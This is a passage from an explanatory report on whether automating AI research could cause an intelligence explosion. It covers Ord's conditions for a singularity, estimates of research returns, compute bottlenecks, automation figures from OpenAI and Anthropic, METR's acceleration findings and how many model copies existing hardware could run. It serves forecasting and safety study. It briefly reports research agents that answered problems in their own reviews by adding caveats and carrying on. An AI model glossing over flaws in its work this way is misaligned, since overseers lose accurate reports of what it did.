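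Long before then, improvements would start to run out and r would fall. It must reach zero at the physical limit, where further research has no effect. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to be just above the level of the first AI that can automate the research. People vary widely in ability, and such an AI will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up. The formula may still describe the first thousandfold or millionfold gain well even if it is wrong about the end, just as an exponential curve can describe the early growth of a population that later fills its habitat.

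### Ord's conditions for a singularity

Ord asked in August 2026 exactly what a vertical rise would require. He uses "singularity" in the mathematical sense, for a curve that passes every finite height before some fixed date. If A is a measure of AI's capability and it grows at the rate f(A), then a small gain dA takes a time of dA / f(A). Adding up these times gives the total time to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

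There is a singularity if this total is finite. In the basic model, f(S) is proportional to S^(2−1/r), and the total is finite whenever r is above 1. Economists usually assume a power law like this for convenience, so every loop in those models that grows faster than an exponential also has a singularity.

Ord shows that this isn't true in general. His main example is f(A) = A log A, where the growth rate rises forever but A always stays finite. A grows as a double exponential, which means that its logarithm grows exponentially. If A started at 10 and its logarithm doubled every year, A would be 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. Such a loop might occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's output grew with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from one another. This is a narrow case, since a small increase in difficulty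 would make growth slower than this.

The case becomes much broader once the model includes the time each turn of the loop takes. AI improves in steps because a laboratory finishes one system, uses it for research and then trains the next. Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, the time it takes to cross the gap. A smooth curve describes such short steps well enough, but one turn of an AI loop can take months.

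Ord calls the length of one turn the generation time. If every turn takes a month, the loop completes only 12 in a year. Each turn adds a finite amount, so the total after a year is finite too, however fast the gains are growing. To reach a singularity, the loop would have to complete infinitely many turns in a finite time. Ord's Singularity Theorem gives two conditions, where T₁, T₂ and so on are the generation times and ΔA₁, ΔA₂ and so on are the gains:

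A has a singularity if and only if ΣTₙ converges and ΣΔAₙ grows without limit

The first condition requires the generation times to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Ord calls it the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The second requires only that the gains eventually add up to more than any fixed number, so they can get smaller with every turn as long as they don't shrink too fast.

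A loop must meet both conditions to reach a singularity, however easily it meets one of them. Suppose the nth turn takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … months, is infinite, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is only slightly less, and adds just 1/n to A. The loop finishes infinitely many turns in about 101 months, and A becomes infinite. To gain even 100 units, though, it would need about 10⁴³ turns. The theorem classifies growth curves by whether they reach a singularity, which may have little to do with how useful or dangerous the AI is along the way.

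The theorem also applies to the speed explosion described earlier, in which AIs repeatedly double their own speed. Both conditions hold, because the generation times have a finite sum and the speed grows without limit. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that much smaller gains can still give a finite sum. The sum is finite if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but infinite if it is only n times as fast.

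Generation time, the time one turn of the loop takes, is easily confused with doubling time, the time the AI takes to double in capability. If each turn takes a month and makes the AI 1,024 times as capable, the doubling time is about three days. Growing gains per turn can keep shrinking the doubling time towards zero, but the loop never reaches a singularity if each turn still takes a month.

### What a one-month minimum would change

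Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. A new way of making chips can take decades and a better method of pretraining (the long first stage of training) takes months, though an AI might rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of useful changes soon unless the rest improves too. Eth and Davidson hope that better algorithms will shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Training runs could keep getting shorter this way, though probably not indefinitely.

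Suppose one turn of the loop can never take less than a month in the earlier case, where r = 2 and the first doubling takes a year. If each turn doubles the software's efficiency, the first eight turns each take more than a month. Together they take 38.4 months and make the software 256 times as efficient. Under the formula, the ninth turn would take three quarters of a month, but with the limit it takes a full month, as does every later turn. Efficiency then grows exponentially, by a factor of 4,096 a year.

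Later turns might achieve more than a doubling, because so many AIs would be at work. In a second version, the laboratory upgrades its AI researchers once a month from the start, and each upgrade includes everything they discovered that month. They progress more slowly at first than in the first version, because they work all month with old software. By the end, one month's research produces many doublings.

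| | 1,024-fold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | After 40 months | After 41 months |
| Each turn doubles efficiency and takes at least a month | After 40 months | After 50 months |
| One upgrade a month, with all of that month's discoveries | After 43 months | After 47 months |

With the minimum, growth never becomes infinite, but a millionfold gain is delayed by less than ten months. The absence of a singularity is therefore little reassurance that people would have time to react. Ord similarly points out that a loop that made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of progress into every year.

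Ord expects something like the first version. AI progress grows exponentially at first, at the pace of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and shortens each turn of the loop. Once the turns can't get any shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off when the improvements run out.

Observers inside such a process would find it hard to tell which kind of growth was under way. If AI's capability rose by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times its starting level after a year. This is faster than exponential growth, but it would not lead to a singularity if the pattern continued. Measurements over a limited period can't establish whether a singularity will occur, because the conditions for one concern the whole future of the curve.

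Some measures can also go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates an AI's time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in human working time, before the AI usually fails at it. An AI that never failed at this kind of task would have an infinite time horizon, but that would only mean its success rate was 100%. It might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity.

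### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r for AI systems doing all their own research. Eth and Davidson estimate it from human research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. For algorithms in general, median efficiency on large problems rose by about 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. This gives an r of about 4, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. The research group Epoch AI made more careful estimates for particular fields.

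| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Efficiency with which game-playing AI learns from data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields to modern AI, but its estimated r ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even there the data don't clearly show that r is above 1. The estimate also measures the efficiency of training, whereas the basic model uses the efficiency of running the AIs. Epoch's preliminary work suggested that r for language models was at least as high.

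Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures by judgement. They think r could be up to twice as high after counting improvements that developers add to a trained model, such as better tools and faster ways of running it. New abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, could double it again. This gives a range of about 1 to 4 for past research, which had growing computing power. They lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a loop on fixed chips, because researchers may have depended on more hardware for larger experiments and for ideas that only work at a new scale. The value r = 1 is well inside this range, and the adjustments are larger than the distance from 1 to either end. Eth and Davidson call an explosion "at least decently likely", and the evidence hardly supports a firmer claim.

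In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden later ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. They estimated about a 60% chance that the software loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

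At Eth and Davidson's rough rate of 30-fold a year, three years of progress is a 27,000-fold gain, or nearly 15 doublings. In the basic model, if the first doubling takes a month, a loop with r = 1.2 completes them in about seven and a half months. With r = 1 it needs almost 15 months, and with r = 0.7 nearly 19 years. Ten years of progress would take 49 doublings. The loop with r = 1.2 would finish those in just over nine months, but only if software could improve that much before reaching its limits.

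Those limits are the least certain part of the estimate. The paper's figure came from asking various people how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's, then having others review the answers. In reply to a reader, one of the two co-authors agreed that the true uncertainty is much greater than the simulations assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The 20% figure may therefore be too low, though a guess about an unknown limit is weak evidence either way.

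### Whether the loop already sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors published in September 2026, applies similar reasoning to the present, when people and AI still share the work. Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish automation from what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even when the numbers of people and chips stay the same. Full automation could come without acceleration if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough, and acceleration could begin before full automation if AI helped human researchers enough.

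Their condition multiplies the strengths of the links around the loop:

(return to research) × (research gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is essentially r. The paper sets it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. At r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, so to keep progress from slowing, those 4.5 points must at least double research productivity. By the paper's calculation, this requires a gain of about 15% per point.

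They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff said AI was making them about four times as productive. The sixteenth root of four is 1.09, which gives the 9% gain per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research productivity by slightly less than half. Without more people or chips, each doubling would take about 1.35 times as long as the last, the same as in the basic model with r = 0.7.

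Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4.4% per point. But an average over the whole period hides any recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to increase as AI takes over more of the research, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

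The 15% threshold is no more certain than r. One estimate cited in the paper, which covers all stages of developing a model, is that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research effort still grows threefold a year, dividing the first growth rate by the second gives r ≈ 2.1, and the threshold falls below 8%. If the fourfold figure were right, the loop would then already be self-sustaining. If efficiency rises only 2.5-fold a year, as work by Gundlach and his colleagues suggests for pretraining at the largest scale, the threshold is about 20%. Research effort may also have begun to grow much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. If that extra work produced only ordinary progress, r would be lower than the paper assumes.

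Even a loop that passed the threshold might stay above it only briefly. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use one unit of computation, and that AI can improve only one of them. If it cuts that process's computation by a factor of a thousand, the total falls from 2 units to 1.001, so training becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and his co-authors call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures. Some of the easier improvements are also limited in size. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double the program's speed.

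The gains might also stay within a narrow range of abilities, because AI could keep the loop going by improving algorithms without being able to run a business or treat a patient. Software research could accelerate while the rest of the economy changed slowly, especially if other work depended on data that AI couldn't easily obtain. This would still be a fast takeoff in one kind of work, and it might spread if the AI discovered how to learn unfamiliar work from few examples.

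Predicting that AI research will be automated is therefore different from predicting that progress will accelerate. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. In METR's August 2025 survey, AI experts gave a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong records 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. These forecasts came from different people at different times, so the gap between them may reflect events as well as the difference between the questions. Better estimates would require figures that AI companies mostly keep private, including how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

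## How far computing power and human work still limit the software loop

In the basic model of the software loop, better software depends only on the work of AI researchers, but real AI research also needs experiments. To test a new training method, a researcher has to train a model with it and compare the result with the old method's. Each trial occupies chips for hours or weeks. If a laboratory's AI workforce grows a thousandfold while its stock of chips stays the same, each worker has a thousandth as many chips for testing ideas. Critics of the intelligence explosion argue that the loop would soon stall for this reason. It could also stall because people would have to do, at human speed, the work that AI can't yet do.

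### Extra researchers without extra chips

Economists describe such problems with a production function, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs yields. The usual one in this debate is

F = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here F is research output, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of computing power relative to labour. The exponent ρ sets how easily one can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if σ is below 1, the shortage caps output.

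Suppose ρ = −1 and α = 0.5, which makes σ = 0.5, and start with K = L = 1, so that F = 1. If only labour grows, the formula becomes

F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/L)

Ten times as much labour raises output to 1.82, and a thousand times as much raises it to 1.998. Even unlimited labour can't raise it above 2.

That ceiling would stop a loop that otherwise looks explosive. In the earlier example with r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, software became 1,024 times as efficient in 40 months. If the AI workforce still grows with efficiency but output follows the formula above, the same gain takes about 45 years. Each doubling takes longer than the last, because improvements get harder to find and each extra worker adds less.

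Eth and Davidson replied to this objection in Forethought's report on the software loop that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can test more ideas. Their reply is consistent with the formula if this effect is large enough, because doubling both K and L doubles F whatever the value of σ. If each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the number of useful experiments the chips can run, the bottleneck disappears and the gain takes 40 months again.

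The reply holds if experiments can stay the same size as software improves, but not if researchers have to test ideas on models close to the best current one. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips will probably use each gain in efficiency to train a better model with the same number of operations. An experiment at a tenth of that scale then takes as many operations as it did before, so the number of experiments doesn't rise.

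### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to measure σ for AI research. They used prices. Between 2014 and 2024 computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with computation should respond by buying far more computation per employee, and a company that can't will change the mix very little. In their model,

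ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of computation.

They fitted this equation to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Staff numbers came from a business database and chip prices from rental rates. Wages came from company accounts where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that when wages rose by 10% relative to the price of computation, companies used about 28% more computation per employee. This suggests that labour and chips replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop the loop.

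Whitfill and Wu then redefined K from raw computation to the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as the computation available for research divided by the computation used to train the company's main models. With this definition, the estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

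The estimates conflict because frontier models grew faster than computation got cheaper. If the price of an operation falls to a tenth while a near-frontier experiment comes to need a hundred times as many operations, the experiment costs ten times as much. Unless wages also rise tenfold, computation becomes cheaper relative to labour while experiments become more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computation throughout. Measured in operations, this was a shift towards the cheaper input, which is what we would expect if computation were a good substitute for people. But the same spending also bought experiments that were getting more expensive, which companies apparently couldn't do without.

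The version with experiments describes research more realistically, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computation, so they assumed that it was a third of training computation at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. If the version with raw computation were correct, adding the size of the training runs to the equation should not have changed σ, but it removed the whole effect.

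The value of 2.58 also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices. Another method lowered it to 0.89. They describe all their checks as giving similar results, but this one moves the value below 1, the most important threshold in their own model. If the value is above 1, the loop can explode when r is above 1. If the value is exactly 1, with α = 0.5, r has to be above 2. If the value is below 1, no finite r is enough.

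A value below 1 still doesn't guarantee slow progress. The production function gives these levels of output when chips stay fixed and α = 0.5:

| σ | Source of the value | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | The worked example | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.89 | Whitfill and Wu, raw computation with other chip prices | 2.9 | 16 | 325 |
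| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw computation | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

With σ at 0.89, research could speed up 16-fold before the shortage of chips held it back much further, and a year's progress would at first take about three weeks. The evidence therefore fits anything from no speed-up to an enormous one. It also comes from companies run entirely by people, whose past purchases are a poor guide to what a workforce a thousand times larger would do.

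Automated researchers might get more out of each experiment. If they could learn as much from a run a thousandth the size, the same chips could test a thousand times as many ideas. But small runs can mislead. The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, so a researcher who relied on small experiments would have underrated it.

A survey of OpenAI's staff offers some indirect evidence that computing power is not the only constraint on their research. In November 2026 the company asked 101 employees what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answers in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. Few researchers would offer nearly a third of their computing power if it were all that held them back. The question was hypothetical, though, and the answers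 could change as agents become more plentiful. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expected computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

The stock of chips would probably grow during a real takeoff, if only because better AI would earn money to buy more of them. The economic model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* includes this feedback and the benefits of research in one field for others. Both can offset diminishing returns, so a loop that would die out with a fixed stock of chips might continue in a growing economy, though more slowly, because factories take time to build.

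### How much of the work AI already does

OpenAI measures automation by how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. An AI classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. The measure excludes tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

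If a person redoes every failed task and checking takes no time, agents that succeed at 23% of tasks let a team finish this kind of work 1.3 times as fast, and agents that succeed at 46% let it finish 1.85 times as fast. The real gain is smaller, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, as TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes. Success rates also vary widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks of monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of launching one and 25% of writing the code that runs finished models. The tasks that agents often fail will take up a growing share of people's time as agents take over the rest.

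The figures cover only work that people chose to delegate. Researchers may have started delegating different tasks as the agents improved, which could raise or lower the success rate without any change in the agents' ability. The agents do very little high-level planning. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's specialists credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining specialists said they had developed ideas together with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones.

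Anthropic tries to measure all of its AI research and development, including work that nobody delegates to AI. Its index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AI playing no part to AI finding a problem, solving it and deploying the solution without human involvement. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work had reached this level by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at least at the level where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none was fully autonomous.

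The speed of research doesn't rise in proportion to the share of the work that AI automates. If the 26% now took no time and the rest went on as before, research would move only 1.35 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the next 64%, research would move 2.4 times as fast. Each extra step adds much more speed near the end of the process. Automating 90% of the work could make research ten times as fast, and automating 99% could make it a hundred times as fast, as long as chips didn't run short. A rapid rise in the index may therefore produce only a modest acceleration at first and a much larger one later.

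Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and AI did some of the grading. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method for other laboratories to follow. It is hard to know how much the jump from 1% to 26% depends on how the graders distinguished leading a task from collaborating on it.

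Judgement is probably the hardest part of research to automate, and the evidence about it is mixed. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time the following April. In another Anthropic experiment, nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours on an AI safety problem and closed 97% of a performance gap. Two people had closed 23% of it in a week. But that problem had a score, so the agents could measure their progress.

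*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by a Princeton team and its collaborators, reports a test of research without such a score. The team obtained the main questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of credit and computation to answer them. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data. When their own reviews found problems, they added caveats and carried on. They left more than half of their credit unspent, so neither money nor computation limited them. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, tests with a clear score would miss failures of this kind.

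### Whether progress has accelerated

If automation is speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, one measure of this improvement, had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is only 17% faster. By October, each of the company's researchers was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day. If agents were as productive per hour as people, research labour would have risen almost sevenfold. Either agents are much less productive than that or something else limits progress, though much of the increase in agent use came too recently to have affected finished models.

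METR had much better data. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal figures, including scores for unreleased models, and published their findings on 5 November 2026. On Anthropic's version of the index, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. On those figures, AI alone had raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level.

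Outsiders can't check much of this. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic could remove anything from the report in return for granting access, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The remaining evidence includes polls in which staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the newest model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave the polls very little weight.

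The public scores have other possible explanations. Ord pointed out that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. Without that jump, he estimated the acceleration at about 1.4. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports Ord's objection and the reply that METR relied mainly on the evidence Anthropic removed. The speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster.

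Even a confirmed doubling would not show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing throughout the period, though not at an accelerating rate. A self-sustaining loop would have to speed up without that growth. METR looked for bottlenecks that could stop progress over the next 12 months and found no significant ones in algorithms, data, training computation or the computation available for experiments. It had little confidence in this conclusion, however, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information arrived.

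### How strong the loop would have to be

In September 2026 Naam argued in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the feedback would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, and to progress extremely rapidly by the standards of other technologies. But he doubts this would lead to a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough, because returns would still diminish.

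Naam's range can be compared with Cunningham and his co-authors' condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose the return to research is 1. If AI had made researchers 1.4 times as productive by spring 2026, the low end of METR's survey, the loop would have to be about 7 times stronger to meet the condition. If they were twice as productive, it would have to be 3.6 times stronger, and at the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, 1.8 times. If the return to research is 2, these required increases in strength halve. Naam's range therefore fits a low estimate of how much AI helps.

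Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried to better estimate how much coding agents raise researchers' productivity by looking at the amount of code. Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. He calculated that coding agents must have made each researcher more than twice as productive under any of the standard economic models. This assumes that an average line of code is as useful and concise as before. If agents write longer programs to do the same job, the true gain is smaller.

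Naam's main evidence for weak feedback is that AI does much worse on real research than on tests. In METR's benchmark, an early version of Claude Mythos could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. Inside OpenAI, agents were that reliable only on tasks of about 15 minutes. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* put the figure at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, after adjusting OpenAI's results for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert might finish up to ten times sooner. But this can't explain the whole gap, which is more than thirtyfold for the latest models.

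Short task lengths are good evidence that AI can't yet run a laboratory alone. If a project needs 20 successes in a row on tasks of two to four hours, an agent with a 46% success rate will complete it about once in five million attempts. Short task lengths are weaker evidence about whether AI can speed up research, since people can correct each failure as it happens. In May, METR (2026) similarly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The strength of the feedback may also change, because Naam's multiple describes the loop when people still did most of the hard parts. The gain from each further step of automation should grow until chips become the limit.

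GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, also from September 2026, makes the opposite case. GovAI is an AI policy research organisation, and the paper's many authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argue that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and that automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. They cite the rise from 1% to 26% in Anthropic's index and OpenAI's report that its systems routinely complete tasks that would take staff days. They think the software loop could then overcome diminishing returns and the remaining tasks that are hard to automate, compressing years of progress into months or less, though they call the evidence preliminary.

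Going from thousands of researchers to millions is roughly a thousandfold increase. The table of elasticities shows how much the effect of that increase depends on chips. Research would become 330 times as fast if σ is 2.58, twice as fast if it is 0.5, and no faster if useful experiments have to stay near the frontier. The 26% figure measures labour, not what labour achieves with a fixed number of chips, so it doesn't help to choose between these cases. It also doesn't show that the last tasks will be automated as quickly as the early ones. There is little direct evidence for Naam's assumption that the present strength of the feedback is a good guide to its later strength, or for the GovAI paper's assumption that a vast new workforce would have enough to work with.

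Experts disagree along similar lines. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were in universities. Seventeen expected AI to become excellent at programming first and then to take over AI research. One professor said people would eventually become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them. All but two were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence of automating research, but they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

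The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, found some of them by searching for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and asked participants to suggest others. The interviews took place before most of the automation that OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported. Twenty participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but that doesn't mean they expected an intelligence explosion.

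Computing power came up in ten of the interviews as a reason companies might keep their best research models to themselves. Chips can't run experiments while they are serving customers, and one participant guessed that $100,000 of computation might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. If that is right, a company could ease a shortage of research chips for a while by serving fewer customers, but it would lose some of the revenue that pays for new chips.

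## Hardware that already exists: more copies, more speed, more machines

A company that has just trained a model as capable as its own researchers can get more work out of it by running many copies, running each copy faster, or moving the model onto more machines. Any of these could happen within days of the end of training, because the hardware already exists and no better algorithm is needed.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

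The earlier example cluster could run 100,000 copies of the model it had trained. The same rule of thumb (6ND operations for training, 2N per token for running) works for any model with N parameters and D tokens of training text. A cluster that finishes training in T seconds can then produce

(6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T tokens a second

N cancels out because a larger model increases the computation needed for training and for running in the same proportion. Suppose the training text has 15 trillion tokens and training takes 90 days. In the next 90 days the cluster could process 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.8 million a second, enough for about 580,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. A laboratory with 2,000 researchers would gain a workforce nearly 300 times as large, and the copies would work 168 hours a week.

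A real cluster would run far fewer copies, mainly because of memory. In training, the chips have the whole text and can work on thousands of tokens at once. A running model has to finish each token before it starts the next, and for every token the chips must read all the weights from memory. One reading can serve many copies, but each copy also has to keep its own record of its text in memory.

Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters, which take up 200 gigabytes, and each machine in the cluster has eight chips and 640 gigabytes of memory. Each machine can do enough arithmetic for 16,000 tokens a second and can read its whole memory 40 times a second. If every copy keeps a 22-gigabyte record of the long document it is working on, 20 copies fit in memory alongside the parameters. Each copy produces one token per read, or 40 a second, so the machine produces 800 a second, a twentieth of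 what its arithmetic would allow. The whole cluster runs about 7,200 copies, which do as much work as 29,000 would at 10 tokens a second. Shorter documents and more compact records would let more copies fit.

The calculation also treats 10 tokens a second as one person's work, although a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a one-line answer. Comparisons with the brain give very different numbers. In 1998 Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and Bostrom at about 10¹⁷. The cluster performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second with the 100-billion-parameter model, enough to run about 12,000 AIs at Moravec's estimate but only 12 at Bostrom's.

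Gwern, commenting on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, used the term "neural net overhang" for this large difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Another reader found the difference reassuring, because an AI that takes months to train can't quickly retrain itself. Gwern answered that it could still learn new tasks from a few examples without retraining, and that its owner could train smaller and cheaper models to imitate it. But the owner can't use the same chips to run copies and train a successor at the same time.

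### Fewer copies that think faster

The owner can also use the cluster to run fewer, faster copies. If a machine in the memory example ran only one copy, it would read 222 gigabytes for each token instead of 640. The copy would produce about 115 tokens a second instead of 40, but the machine's total output would fall from 800 tokens a second to about 115.

Spreading each copy over more machines makes it faster still, until the chips spend most of their time exchanging results. One online analysis estimated that cutting total output by a factor of k could make each copy k² times as fast, up to fairly large values of k. By that rule, a fivefold cut would turn the ideal cluster's 580,000 copies at 10 tokens a second into about 4,600 copies at 250. In the single-machine example, by contrast, a sevenfold cut makes the copy only about three times as fast.

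The same analysis's median guess was that human-level AI would think five times as fast as people even without this trade, with a plausible range of half to 20 times human speed. With the fivefold reduction in output, the median would rise to 125 times human speed. These figures are rough and depend on how large such a model turns out to be.

### The 2010 argument about late AI

Several writers, including Moravec, had predicted human-level AI by extrapolating the growth of computing power. They expected cheap computers to match the brain within a few decades, and suitable software to follow within another decade or two. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered what would happen if the software took much longer.

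Sandberg explained their reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest project can afford a big enough computer. There will be little spare computing power for more copies, so at first an intelligence explosion can go only as fast as hardware improves. If software is the obstacle, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time somebody finds them, there will be far more hardware than one AI needs. The first AI's owner could use this hardware overhang to run many copies, or fewer copies that are faster or larger.

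For example, suppose the largest project can afford a computer big enough to run one copy of the AI today, but the software arrives 20 years later. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the same budget will then pay for 1,024 copies. Sandberg concluded that people who are pessimistic about software should expect AI to arrive late and take off sharply. He found it hard to argue coherently for an AI that arrives late and improves smoothly.

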